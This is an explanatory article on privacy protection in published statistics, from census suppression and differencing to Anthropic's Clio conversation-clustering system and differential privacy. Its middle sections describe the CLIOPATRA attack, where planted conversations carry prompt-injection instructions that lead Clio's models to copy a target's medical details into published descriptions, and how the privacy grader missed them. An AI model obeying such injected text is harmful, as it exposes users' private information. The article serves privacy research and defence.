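Suppose a company counts the users who asked about debt, by town and cause, and withholds any count below ten.

| | Unpaid tax | Gambling | Medical bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastham | 14 | 3 | 23 | 40 |
| Millbrook | 21 | 17 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 20 | 35 | 90 |

Hiding the 3 alone does nothing, because anyone can subtract 14 and 23 from 40. The company therefore has to hide another number in that row, such as the 14. A reader can still get 3 by subtracting 17 from 20 in the gambling column, so the company has to hide the 17 too. It also has to hide the 21, or a reader could work out the 17 from the rest of the Millbrook row. With all four numbers hidden, the count of Eastham gamblers could be anything from 0 to 17. Statisticians call hiding the small count primary suppression, and hiding the other three complementary suppression.

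Here the company loses three harmless numbers to protect one. The US Census Bureau considered suppression for its 2020 census. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) adapted the rules from 1980 and applied them to the tables that states use to draw voting districts. They found that primary suppression alone would have blanked up to 83.8% of the cells.

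Rounding loses less information. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has used a "10-5 rule", which its *Overview of statistical disclosure control* describes as withholding counts below ten and rounding the rest to the nearest five. Under this rule, the Eastham row in the invented table would become 15, a blank, 25 and a total of 40. A reader could still work out that the blank stands for between one and six gamblers, but not the exact number. The total is at most 42 and the two visible counts are at least 13 and 23, which leaves at most six, and the gambling column shows that there is at least one.

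ONS also uses cell key perturbation, which makes small random changes to the counts. In the usual design, the same group of records gets the same change every time, so nobody can remove the noise by requesting the same table repeatedly and averaging the answers.

Before making any tables, the agency swaps the records of some households with those of similar households in other places, often choosing the households that stand out most. Someone who finds an unusual record in Eastham then can't be sure it describes anyone who lives there. Swapping was the main protection for the 2010 US census.

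### One conversation left over

Anthropic gives an example of how subtraction can reveal a small count in Clio's output. In a cluster of 100 conversations, Claude rates the user's frustration as low in 70% and medium in 29%. Clio withholds the count for "high" because it is too small, but a reader can subtract the published percentages from 100% and find that it is exactly one conversation.

Whether a reader can work out the leftover count depends on what else Clio publishes. If the minimum were 50, Clio would withhold the 29% as well, and a reader would know only that 30 conversations were medium or high. In a cluster of 10,000, with percentages rounded to whole numbers, the leftover count could be anywhere from 0 to 200, unless Anthropic also published the exact counts. Reporting "medium or high" as a single answer would prevent the problem in a cluster of any size.

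Anthropic considers a recovered count harmful only if it helps someone learn about a person or a small group. This is reasonable for a count of frustrated users, since it does not show who was frustrated. A count of users who had mentioned a crime would be more worrying if a colleague already knew that Maria was the only person in the cluster who had.

### Two reports that differ by one person

Subtraction also works between reports, where statisticians call it differencing. Suppose a company reports that 31 of the 52 Eastham nurses who asked about tax debts had undeclared income. Maria then deletes her account, and the company updates the figure to 30 of 51. Both groups have more than 50 people, but anyone who knows that Maria was the one who left can work out that she had undeclared income.

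Averages can reveal an amount in the same way. If $\bar{x}_n$ is the average for all $n$ people and $\bar{x}_{n-1}$ is the average without Maria, her own figure is

$$x = n\,\bar{x}_n-(n-1)\,\bar{x}_{n-1}.$$

Suppose the 52 nurses owe 3,000 euros on average and the remaining 51 owe 2,933.33. The totals are 156,000 and 149,600 euros, so Maria owes 6,400. Even if the company rounds both averages to the nearest euro, the estimate will be within about 52 euros of her actual debt.

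Rounding the counts to the nearest five would hide the change from 31 to 30, because both become 30. But counts of 33 and 32 would become 35 and 30, and a reader who knows that only one person left could be certain that she had been counted. Rounding to the nearest five fails to hide a change of one about one time in five.

*10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) compares minimum group sizes and finds that none is best, and that raising the minimum can sometimes increase the risk. One way this could happen is that analysts widen their groups to reach a high minimum, and the groups then overlap almost entirely. For example, one analyst might report on nurses aged 30 to 44 and another on nurses aged 30 to 45. Both groups are large, but they differ only by the nurses aged 45, and there may be only one. To catch this, somebody has to compare each new table with everything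 already published.

### Groups that share a secret

Sweeney's k-anonymity leaves at least $k$ candidates for anyone searching by quasi-identifiers, but it doesn't require the candidates' private information to differ. A large group can therefore expose its members in the same way as the group of three teachers with gambling debts. Suppose a dataset contains 50 nurses in their forties from Eastham, all of whom told a chatbot that they had depression. The group satisfies k-anonymity with $k=50$, but anyone who knows that Maria is in it learns that she has depression.

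In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to deal with this. It requires each group of records with the same quasi-identifiers to contain at least $l$ "well-represented" values of the private attribute. The simplest version counts different values, so the group of 50 would fail even at $l=2$. But if one of the nurses had anxiety instead, the group would pass, and a reader who guessed that Maria had depression would still have a 98% chance of being right.

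A stricter version measures how evenly the values are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the group with value $i$, it requires

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i \ge \ln l.$$

For 49 people with depression and one with anxiety, the left side is 0.098, far below the 0.693 needed for $l=2$. This version is too strict for many statistics. When there are only two possible answers, a group passes at $l=2$ only if exactly half the people give each one, so a company could not report that a condition was rare. Neither version takes into account what the values mean. Five kinds of cancer count as five different values, though each one reveals that the person has cancer.

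Not every such inference is a disclosure, as the national survey example showed. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own record. By this test, the group of 50 nurses is a borderline case. Even without Maria's record, a reader would see that the other 49 nurses all had depression and could guess that she did too, but including her record makes that certain.

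### Rebuilding the records

Each published total is an equation that the hidden records must satisfy, and enough equations can leave only one solution. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this can happen even when every total contains some error. In their model, each of $n$ people has a secret value of 0 or 1. An attacker can choose any set of these people and ask how many have a 1, and each answer is wrong by at most $E$.

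If the attacker gets an answer for every possible set of people, any list of secrets that fits all the answers is wrong about at most $4E$ people. One such set is the people for whom the attacker's list has a 1 but the truth is 0. The true total for this set is zero, so the published answer is at most $E$. The attacker's total equals the number of people in the set and must be within $E$ of the published answer, so the set contains at most $2E$ people. The same argument applies to people for whom the list has a 0 but the truth is 1, which brings the limit to $4E$. With 1,000 people and errors of up to ten, the attacker gets at least 960 people's secrets right.

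Nobody could ask about all $2^{1000}$ sets, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of randomly chosen sets is enough when the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, about 32 for 1,000 people. A publisher who answers many questions therefore has to make each answer considerably less accurate than slight rounding would.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people in its 2010 census, many of them for single blocks. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a total population of one. Other tables showed that the block had one White man aged 25 to 29 and no Hispanic residents, so combining the tables revealed the only resident's sex, age range, race and ethnicity.

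Abowd and colleagues did the same for the whole country, using equation-solving software and 34 sets of tables containing about 5 billion independent numbers. Two of the sets gave the number of men and women in each of 38 age groups in every block, so the only unknowns were each person's race and ethnicity and, within some age groups, their exact age.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of different reconstructions would fit the tables, and that the Bureau had reported on only one. Abowd and colleagues measured how much these reconstructions could differ and found that, when ages are grouped, only one set of records fits in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can confirm this from public data. Nationwide, no other reconstruction could change more than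 20.1% of the records. Muralidhar's objection therefore has some force, but only for the remaining blocks.

The rebuilt records describe the census after swapping, so they do not always match people's original answers. Abowd and colleagues found that 91.9% matched the original responses on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% matched when the exact age had to be right.

To attach names, the researchers matched the rebuilt records to two lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. One list came from commercial databases, and the other came from the census, to represent what an attacker with excellent information might have. The researchers then checked whether the race and ethnicity in each matched record were the ones that person had reported. The table shows the share of attempts that were right, alongside the accuracy of two ways of guessing from the makeup of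 the block.

| People and attacker's list | Attack | Guess the block's most common answer | Guess in proportion to the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality list | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed people, commercial list | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people, census-quality list | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

### Is it better than guessing?

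The first two rows support a well-known criticism. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had not compared its early results with what random guessing would achieve. They simulated blocks of people with random ages and sexes, then guessed age and sex combinations at random and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right in 77.8% of cases, so about 40.9% of random guesses should match somebody on age, sex, race and ethnicity, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported.

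*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* reaches a similar conclusion using real census data instead of simulated people. Abowd and colleagues concede that guessing does about as well for the whole population.

They argue that the average hides the people most at risk. In a block where nearly everyone is White, guessing "White" is usually right and reveals little. The most exposed people in the table are 3.4 million who lived in a block with only one possible solution, differed from its most common race and ethnicity, and shared their combination of sex and age group with nobody else there. With the census-quality list, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. It found none for the others, apparently because swapping had moved their records elsewhere.

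Proportional guessing, which is right 20% of the time, is a fairer baseline than guessing the most common answer, which is almost bound to fail for people chosen for being different. The 95% may also overstate how confident an attacker could be. Abowd and colleagues chose this group using people's real answers, while an attacker sees only the rebuilt records, and a record that stands out might have been moved there by swapping. Even so, guessing from neighbors cannot explain the gap between 95% and 20%, which comes from these people's own answers.

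Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation also did much worse in blocks with fewer than ten people, where people are easiest to single out. It got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time there, while the Bureau's early attack matched all four details just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper suggest that the Bureau mostly had the right five-year age group and was guessing the exact age within it. That may well be true, but someone who already knows a neighbor's age wouldn't need to guess it.

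Swapping more households would not have solved the problem. When Abowd and colleagues swapped half of all households, 77.9% of the attack's attempts on the most exposed people were still correct. For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with random noise added under differential privacy.

The harm from the published 2010 tables is harder to establish. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that race, age and sex are not very sensitive, are often available elsewhere, and would not be worth an attacker's effort. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, though they did not test this. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider using the census to reveal a named person's answers. The review *Anonymization* found no other documented case of anyone rebuilding records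 this way from real published statistics. The attack is good evidence that detailed tables can reveal individual records, but not that criminals or advertisers have used the tables for this purpose.

### Finding one person in an average

An attacker can sometimes tell that a person is in a dataset without rebuilding any records. Researchers who study the genetics of a disease compare patients with other people at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA varies. They used to freely publish the average frequency of each variant, because an average over 1,000 patients seemed to hide each individual.

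Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. Their method needs the target's own DNA profile and the average frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position $j$ it calculates

$$D_j=|Y_j-P_j|-|Y_j-M_j|,$$

where $Y_j$ is the frequency of the variant in the target (0, 0.5 or 1), $P_j$ is its frequency in the reference population and $M_j$ is its frequency in the study. The result is positive if the target is closer to the study than to the reference population. One position reveals almost nothing, but if the target is in the study, there will be slightly more positive results than chance would produce, and over enough positions the difference becomes unmistakable.

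Homer and colleagues tested this by mixing real DNA. In mixtures from more than 40 people, they correctly determined whether each target's DNA was present, even when each target had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. In simulations, they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from a thousand people.

A simplified case shows why the number of published averages matters so much. Suppose a study of $N$ people reports the averages of $s$ independent yes-or-no traits, each present in half the population. If the target took part, the combined evidence will on average be

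$$z\approx\sqrt{\frac{s}{N}}$$

standard deviations above what it would be for an outsider. With 50,000 traits and 1,000 people, $z$ is about 7, which leaves almost no room for doubt. With 50 traits it is about 0.2, which is useless to an attacker.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2008) reports that it removed such averages from its public databases on August 25, four days before the paper was published, and required researchers to apply for them. Other institutions, including the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England, did the same. NIH noted that an attacker would already need data on at least 10,000 positions in the target's DNA, and would learn only that the target was in the dataset. But if the dataset covers patients with one disease, being in it also reveals the target's diagnosis.

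On November 1, 2018, NIH (2018) announced that it would make most of these results public again. According to *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, NIH knew of no case in which anyone had identified a participant this way, except in research designed to show that it was possible. The restriction alone can't explain the lack of known cases, because scientists had continued to publish similar results in papers and other databases. NIH kept the limits for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those on isolated communities or stigmatized traits.

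### From census tables to conversation clusters

Conversation clusters are most like the group of 50 nurses, because their members share a subject by design. Everyone in a cluster about ending a marriage has discussed ending a marriage, whether it has 50 members or 5,000. Requiring varied answers would defeat the purpose of clustering, so Clio has to keep readers from finding out who is in a cluster. This is harder when the cluster describes a recognizable community, such as one small congregation, because people in that community may be able to narrow the possibilities to a few members. The minimum size also works as intended only if the other accounts belong to real users, and an attacker could plant conversations to reach it.

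Subtraction works mainly on multiple-choice questions, because every conversation falls under either a published answer or a missing one. It reveals much less about open-ended clusters, because subtracting the published cluster sizes from the sample size gives only the combined number of conversations in all the clusters that Clio or Anthropic's reviewers removed.

Random sampling makes differencing much harder. Anthropic draws a new sample for each study and argues that combining studies is therefore not an effective way to identify anyone. If the hypothetical company with 100 million conversations drew two samples of 250,000, any given conversation would have a one in 400 chance of being in each sample and a one in 160,000 chance of being in both. A cluster that averages 140 conversations would typically change by about 17 between samples by chance, which would hide the effect of adding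 or removing one conversation.

Sampling protects heavy users less. Someone who had 500 of the 100 million conversations would have a 71% chance of appearing at least once in a given sample. An attacker would not know which counts included that person, but could be fairly confident that some did.

Reconstruction is unlikely with the amount of data that Clio studies publish today. The census attack had about 16 independent numbers for every person. A Clio study that released 2,500 counts from 250,000 conversations would provide one number for every hundred conversations. An attacker who rebuilt the answers would also have trouble attaching names to them, because no public list shows how often each person corrects a chatbot.

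Membership inference is weak for the same reason. If a study reported 20 yes-or-no totals for a cluster of 140 conversations, the formula above would give a $z$ of about 0.4, even if the attacker knew the target's answer to every question. Reaching a $z$ of 3 would take about 1,260 independent totals for that one cluster.

Combining facets could change this quickly. Suppose a study asks ten questions with four possible answers each. Tables for every pair of questions would contain 720 counts, and tables for every set of three would contain 7,680. A single table combining all ten would have more than a million cells for 250,000 conversations, so most would be empty and many of the others would hold just one conversation. Clio withholds combinations below its minimum, but as the debt table showed, a reader may be able to work out the withheld counts from the larger ones. Clio's limit of two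 facets at a time, which Huang and colleagues had to work around, is therefore an important protection.

Repeated reports on the same people would weaken the protection from sampling. If a company published new figures every month for a fixed panel of users, a reader could compare the months before and after somebody joined or left. Similarly, if the company corrected an old release by removing one user's conversations, anyone with a copy of the original could subtract the new totals from the old ones. Clusters would be harder to compare because k-means draws new boundaries on every run, but this would not protect multiple-choice totals.

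Anthropic says it would reconsider its view of differencing if it ever ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows users over time. Drawing new users for each report would avoid the problem, but researchers then couldn't see how the same person's use of Claude changes, which is the main reason to follow users over time.

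## Can conversation summaries be made to leak?

Conversation summaries can be made to leak in a laboratory. In March 2026 researchers published an attack in which they planted conversations in a copy of Clio and got it to reveal the illnesses of chosen people. Anthropic's test had found no private information in Clio's output, but that test used no conversations written to cause a leak. The attack would be much harder on the live system, mainly because Anthropic studies a random sample of conversations and an attacker cannot make that sample include a particular person's.

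### Anthropic's own test

Clio's four layers of protection are its instructions to the small model, the minimum group size, its instructions to the larger model, and the final privacy grade. Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at three stages by having a model grade the text on the five-point privacy scale, where 1 and 2 are failing grades.

| Stage | Share graded 1 or 2 |
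|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Cluster names and descriptions | None |

Almost every cluster got a 5, a few got a 4, and none got a 3 or lower. The team also tested the grader on 1,237 examples. About half were real cluster descriptions, and the rest were descriptions to which the team had added made-up private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The grader judged 98% of them correctly.

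The test was small. Tamkin and colleagues say it covered 5,000 conversations, although a list of experiments in the same paper gives 25,000. At 50 to 100 conversations per cluster, 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 to 100 clusters. Finding no failures in 100 clusters would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and a full run can have thousands of clusters.

The grader also checks only for identifying details, so it would pass a description that revealed a secret about someone the reader could already recognize.

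### Marked secrets

Another way to test for leaks is to put known secrets into the conversations and search the output for them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 3,000 invented conversations on 24 topics. About 60% contained a "canary", a made-up email address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase. The software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting examples from it.

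The descriptions leaked at least one canary from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, because each description quoted very little of its cluster. The risk to any one user was fairly low, at about 3%, but a company that published the descriptions would have exposed somebody in nearly every cluster.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and masked any text that looked like an email address, phone number, ZIP code or canary. No canaries leaked after that, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta did not test the two measures separately, but the masking probably prevented most of the leaks, since all 32 remaining clusters still contained canaries that a description could have quoted. The test was also unfairly easy for the masking program, which was built to recognize the canaries. It would not have masked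 Maria's undeclared night shifts.

Clio's descriptions should be much safer than these, because Anthropic tells its models to describe conversations in general terms and leave out private details. That protection works only if the models follow Anthropic's instructions rather than someone else's.

### Filling a cluster around one person

The CLIOPATRA attack, which Annamalai and colleagues will present at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gives the models other instructions. The attacker cannot see anyone else's conversations, but he knows a few facts about his target, can talk to the chatbot from his own accounts, and can read the published clusters. Annamalai and colleagues also assume he knows which models the system uses and its minimum group size.

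Suppose a colleague knows that Maria, a nurse, asked Claude for help with a tax debt, and he wants to know how she got into debt. Clio deletes any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. The colleague has 49 conversations with Claude in which a nurse asks for help with a tax debt, and k-means puts them in the same cluster because they are so similar. Clio would delete this cluster, but keeps it if Maria's conversation brings the total to 50. The minimum group size was supposed to hide Maria among 49 other people, but the other 49 conversations all belong to her colleague.

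The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* calls CLIOPATRA "a new and clever take on an old attack". The old attack is to fill a group with fake members, which works against any minimum group size that counts records without checking who they come from.

The colleague would learn very little from this alone, because the larger model describes what most of a cluster has in common and would ignore the one conversation that differed. The new part is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model is only supposed to analyze. Each planted conversation contains instructions for both of Clio's models. If the attack works, the small model copies part of the conversation into the summary instead of paraphrasing it. The copied part is an instruction for the larger model to include the private details it finds in the cluster. Only Maria's summary has any, so the published description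 might mention undeclared night shifts.

The colleague has no control over Maria's conversation. The attack fails if k-means puts her conversation in a different cluster, or if the small model leaves the night shifts out of her summary.

### Why the layers fail together

Layers of protection work best when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently missed a tenth of private details, only one detail in a thousand would get past all three. Tamkin and colleagues warned that private information could survive several stages of Clio if those stages' failures were correlated.

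CLIOPATRA makes the safeguards' failures correlated. The small model and the larger model both follow written instructions, and the larger model reads the small one's output, so an instruction that survives the first step also reaches the larger model. The minimum group size does not depend on a model, but an attacker can meet it by planting enough conversations.

The grader failed too, though apparently for another reason. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had correctly identified a person's disease. It flagged none, and a stronger grader model made no difference. More than half got a 5, the best grade. The grader's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common details, and that the symptoms were generic.

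That answer was reasonable on the grader's scale, because a stranger could not identify anyone from a description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer and trouble breathing. But the attacker already knew who the man was and wanted to find out about the cancer. This is attribute disclosure, which the scale hardly measures. Anthropic's 2026 threat model counts it as a privacy harm if someone can infer that a particular person has a serious medical condition, so the grader doesn't check for one of the harms the company says it wants to prevent.

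Anthropic could tell its models to ignore instructions inside conversations, but Annamalai and colleagues note that determined attackers have beaten many defenses against prompt injection. Some newer defenses, designed mainly for AI agents, keep instructions and data apart in the software itself. It is unclear how they would work in a system that has to summarize whatever people write.

### What the attack recovered

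Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio from its published prompts and ran it on 1,000 real WildChat conversations, with an average of 50 per cluster. They then had Claude write 100 target conversations based on artificial patient records and added them one at a time. In each target conversation, the user asks about someone in their life, such as a father or a patient, and mentions that person's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, so a leak could expose someone who may never have used the chatbot.

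The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to pick the right disease from a list of 47. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could guess the disease from those facts alone for 22 of the 100 targets.

The simplest version of the attack searched the cluster descriptions for the known facts and the name of a disease, and guessed if it found nothing. A second version had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the descriptions. A third used the simple search but gave no answer if it found nothing. The table shows the results for copies of Clio built with four families of models.

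| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted cluster | Correct, simple search | Correct, model reads descriptions | Correct when allowed not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89 | 71 | 81 | 64 of 65 answers |
| Gemma | 46 | 37 | 44 | 19 of 19 |
| LLaMA | 52 | 37 | 42 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude | 43 | 34 | 39 | 17 of 17 |

The last column is the best measure of how much leaked, because the two before it include lucky guesses. With Claude models, the simple search found 34 diseases, but it read only 17 of them in the descriptions and guessed the rest. A better guesser would raise the totals without leaking more information. When the researchers gave the guessing model examples to learn from, it got 36 right instead of 22, and the simple search's total against Claude rose from 34 to 44.

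The answers that the attack read from the descriptions were almost always right, whereas guessing would have been right for only 16% to 24% of the same targets. The one mistake occurred because Qwen's small model had written the wrong disease in a summary. The samples are small, and even 17 correct answers out of 17 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. But the attacker can tell which answers came from the descriptions and which were guesses, so the attack is more dangerous than its average success rate suggests.

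Claude gave the best protection, probably because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for it. Even so, Claude 3 Haiku included the disease in 49% of its summaries of the target conversations before any attack. It less often included the details that the attacker needed to draw the target into his cluster, keeping the patient's age in 22% of summaries and symptoms in 27%.

An attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one could recover 26 diseases from the Claude version. A disguised form of the attack, designed to produce descriptions that look harmless to a reviewer, still recovered 25. About 15% of the disguised descriptions contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, compared with all of the undisguised ones. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would miss the disguised descriptions.

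They also tested whether an attacker could steal passwords too random to guess. They wrote 100 requests to build an app, each containing a random 24-character key of the kind programs use as a password. An attacker who knew the type of app and the company's name recovered 56 of the keys from the Claude version. However, the requests had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have made Claude more likely to copy it into the summary.

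### Fewer leaks in larger samples

Real Clio studies use far more than 1,000 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues repeated the attack on Claude with larger samples, still assuming five known symptoms and about 50 conversations per cluster, and it worked much less often.

| WildChat conversations in the sample | Diseases recovered from 100 targets |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2 |

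A larger sample has more clusters, so the target's conversation could join more clusters besides the planted one. With only two successes, the true rate at a sample size of 100,000 could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Both answers were correct, but a guesser who knew five symptoms was right 53% of the time, and would get both right 28% of the time.

The researchers consider even two leaks serious because a private system should protect every user, not just the average one. Anthropic shares that goal, but it judges an attack partly by whether anyone would find it worth the effort.

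### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. The company acknowledged that such attacks pose a risk, questioned whether this one was practical, and described several protections it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic began publishing results from outside researchers' studies. The company explains in its threat model for that program why it doesn't consider planted conversations a serious risk.

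Anthropic reveals which dates a study covers only after it ends, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample of very heavy traffic, form a large enough cluster, and get past both the grader and the staff who read every cluster before release. Anthropic concludes that the attack is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

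The researchers answer that the new program gives some outsiders this information in advance. A member of a research team, or an acquaintance, could know the question and roughly when the study will take place. In the 2026 pilot, the partnerships began in February and the conversations came from April and May, so a dishonest partner might have had time to plant some. Anthropic considers a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to design a harmful study. It runs every study on WildChat first, which could catch a suspicious question but would not reveal conversations planted among those of Claude's users. The Imperial College audit did not test this combination of advance knowledge and planted conversations either.

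This risk is narrow for now because Anthropic chose three groups it already knew. It will grow if Anthropic opens the program to many more researchers, which the company says it hopes to do.

### What random sampling prevents

Anthropic's strongest argument is random sampling, because an attacker can plant as many conversations as he likes without making the company more likely to pick his target's. Suppose again that users hold 100 million conversations and a study samples 250,000. If $n$ is the sample size, $N$ is the total and $s$ is the chance that the attack works once the target's conversation is in the sample, the chance of success is

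$$P=\frac{n}{N}\times s=\frac{1}{400}\times 0.02=\frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

The 2% figure comes from the test with 100,000 conversations and may be too high for a larger sample. To get an average of 49 planted conversations into the sample, the attacker would have to plant 19,600. An attacker who didn't care whom he exposed could target 20,000 people and expect about one success, but he would have to plant 392 million conversations, nearly four times the company's normal traffic.

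Sampling also makes a successful result less trustworthy. The target's conversation was always in the data in the laboratory, but in a real study it usually would not be, and somebody else's conversation could complete the planted cluster. If ten other conversations among the 100 million fitted the known facts equally well, a leaked disease would belong to the target only about one time in eleven. An attacker who knew only common facts, such as an age and a symptom, therefore would not match the near-perfect accuracy seen in the laboratory, though one who knew something unique, such as the name of the target's company, might.

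Sampling protects people much less when a study covers a narrow subject. If a company selected 500,000 conversations about health and sampled half of them, about 100 planted conversations would be enough. Real medical conversations would be more likely to draw the attacker's target into other clusters, but such a study would still be the obvious one to attack, because the attack is easier and the secrets are worth more.

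### Could someone plant thousands of conversations?

Annamalai and colleagues say that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how impractical it is to insert large numbers of conversations, and that Anthropic's reports describe people doing this routinely. Anthropic's September 2026 account of rival companies copying Claude says that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that rate, inserting 19,600 one-message conversations would take less than ten minutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

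These cases show that a well-funded organization could plant enough conversations, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so in Clio's research studies. The networks in the February report sent their traffic through Anthropic's service for developers and outside cloud companies, while the 2026 pilot included only consumer accounts. The 2024 spam network did use automated consumer accounts, on the free version of Claude. But a jealous colleague is unlikely to run thousands of them, and a company able to do so has more profitable uses for them than finding out about one person's illness. A government that wanted to learn about a particular dissident might find it worth the effort.

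The planted conversations would also be conspicuous. Anthropic says it recognizes copying campaigns partly because variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. An attacker could vary his wording, but his conversations would have to stay similar enough for Clio to put them in one cluster, and a safety run of Clio would group them the same way. Staff would still have to notice that a cluster of ordinary medical questions was suspicious. Banning the accounts would protect the target only if Anthropic also removed their conversations from the study before publishing it.

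Human review is harder to assess. Anthropic's staff would probably stop a description that gave one patient's age, symptoms and disease. They might well miss a description that disguised these details, because they read cluster descriptions without seeing the conversations behind them.

### Making the attack harder

Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum group sizes would help in two ways. With a minimum of 500, an attacker would need 499 conversations in the sample and would have to plant about 200,000 to get them. The larger model also receives only 50 random summaries from each cluster, so in a cluster of 500, the target's summary would have only a 10% chance of reaching it.

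The same limit affects an attacker who plants extra conversations because they don't know the minimum. In the test with 100,000 conversations, 1,000 planted conversations drew in 9 of the 100 targets when Claude models ran Clio. The larger model would have had about a 5% chance of reading each target's summary.

Leaving diseases and other sensitive facts out of the summaries would stop these leaks earlier, since the larger model can't reveal facts it never receives. But researchers then couldn't use Clio to study what people ask about particular illnesses. Another option is to limit mathematically how much any one conversation can affect the output. Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania, which does this, resisted the attack better than Clio's grader, though one of them, Peter Kairouz of Google Research, also helped create Urania.

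Annamalai and colleagues believe that other companies' systems have similar weaknesses, but they have not attacked those systems. In Microsoft's study of health conversations, a model both sorted the summaries into groups and named the groups, so an attacker might be able to use planted instructions to direct the model to put the target's summaries in a particular group. Even with OpenAI's fixed labels, an attacker could add enough of his own accounts to a group to reach the minimum of 100 users, then subtract his own conversations from the total.

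## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person or one conversation from a published result, whatever else they know. Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise to the figures. The noise barely changes the figures for large groups, but it can hide small groups completely.

Differential privacy adds noise to totals, so an attacker who fills a group with his own accounts and subtracts them from the total cannot be sure whether the remainder is a person or noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim proved that too many accurate totals expose the records behind them.

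### The definition

Imagine two datasets that are identical, except that one includes Maria's conversation about her tax debt and the other does not. A program $M$ that turns a dataset into a report is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and for every set $S$ of possible reports. In words, including Maria's conversation can make a given result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would have been without her, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Leaving her out can't change the odds by more than that either. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 148 when it is 5.

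If $\delta$ is zero, the factor also limits how much a report can change somebody's beliefs. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that Maria's conversation is in the data. After reading the report, he can be at most 11% sure if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 23% sure if it is 1, and 94% sure if it is 5. These limits hold even if he wrote every other conversation in the dataset, a case in which a minimum group size would not protect Maria.

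The allowance $\delta$ has to be tiny because it can permit complete failures of privacy. Nobody would deliberately build a program that published each conversation in full with a probability of one in 100,000, but such a program would satisfy the definition with $\delta=10^{-5}$. In a sample of 250,000, it would expose two or three people.

Differential privacy does not prevent inferences about people in general, because the report would support them almost equally well without Maria's conversation.

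### Noise on a count of 60

Suppose that 60 conversations in a dataset are about tax debts. The simplest way to publish this count privately is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number $x$ drawn with probability density

$$p(x)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon|x|}.$$

Small errors are the most likely, and large ones become exponentially rarer. Without Maria's conversation the true count would be 59. For any published figure $y$, the two datasets differ in how likely they were to produce it by a factor of

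$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon|y-60|}}{e^{-\varepsilon|y-59|}}\le e^{\varepsilon},$$

because the distances from $y$ to 60 and to 59 can differ by at most one. The count therefore meets the definition with $\delta=0$.

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 1.4 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 14 when it is 0.1. The published count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and within 30 when it is 0.1. With the smaller $\varepsilon$, a true count of 60 could easily be published as 40 or 80.

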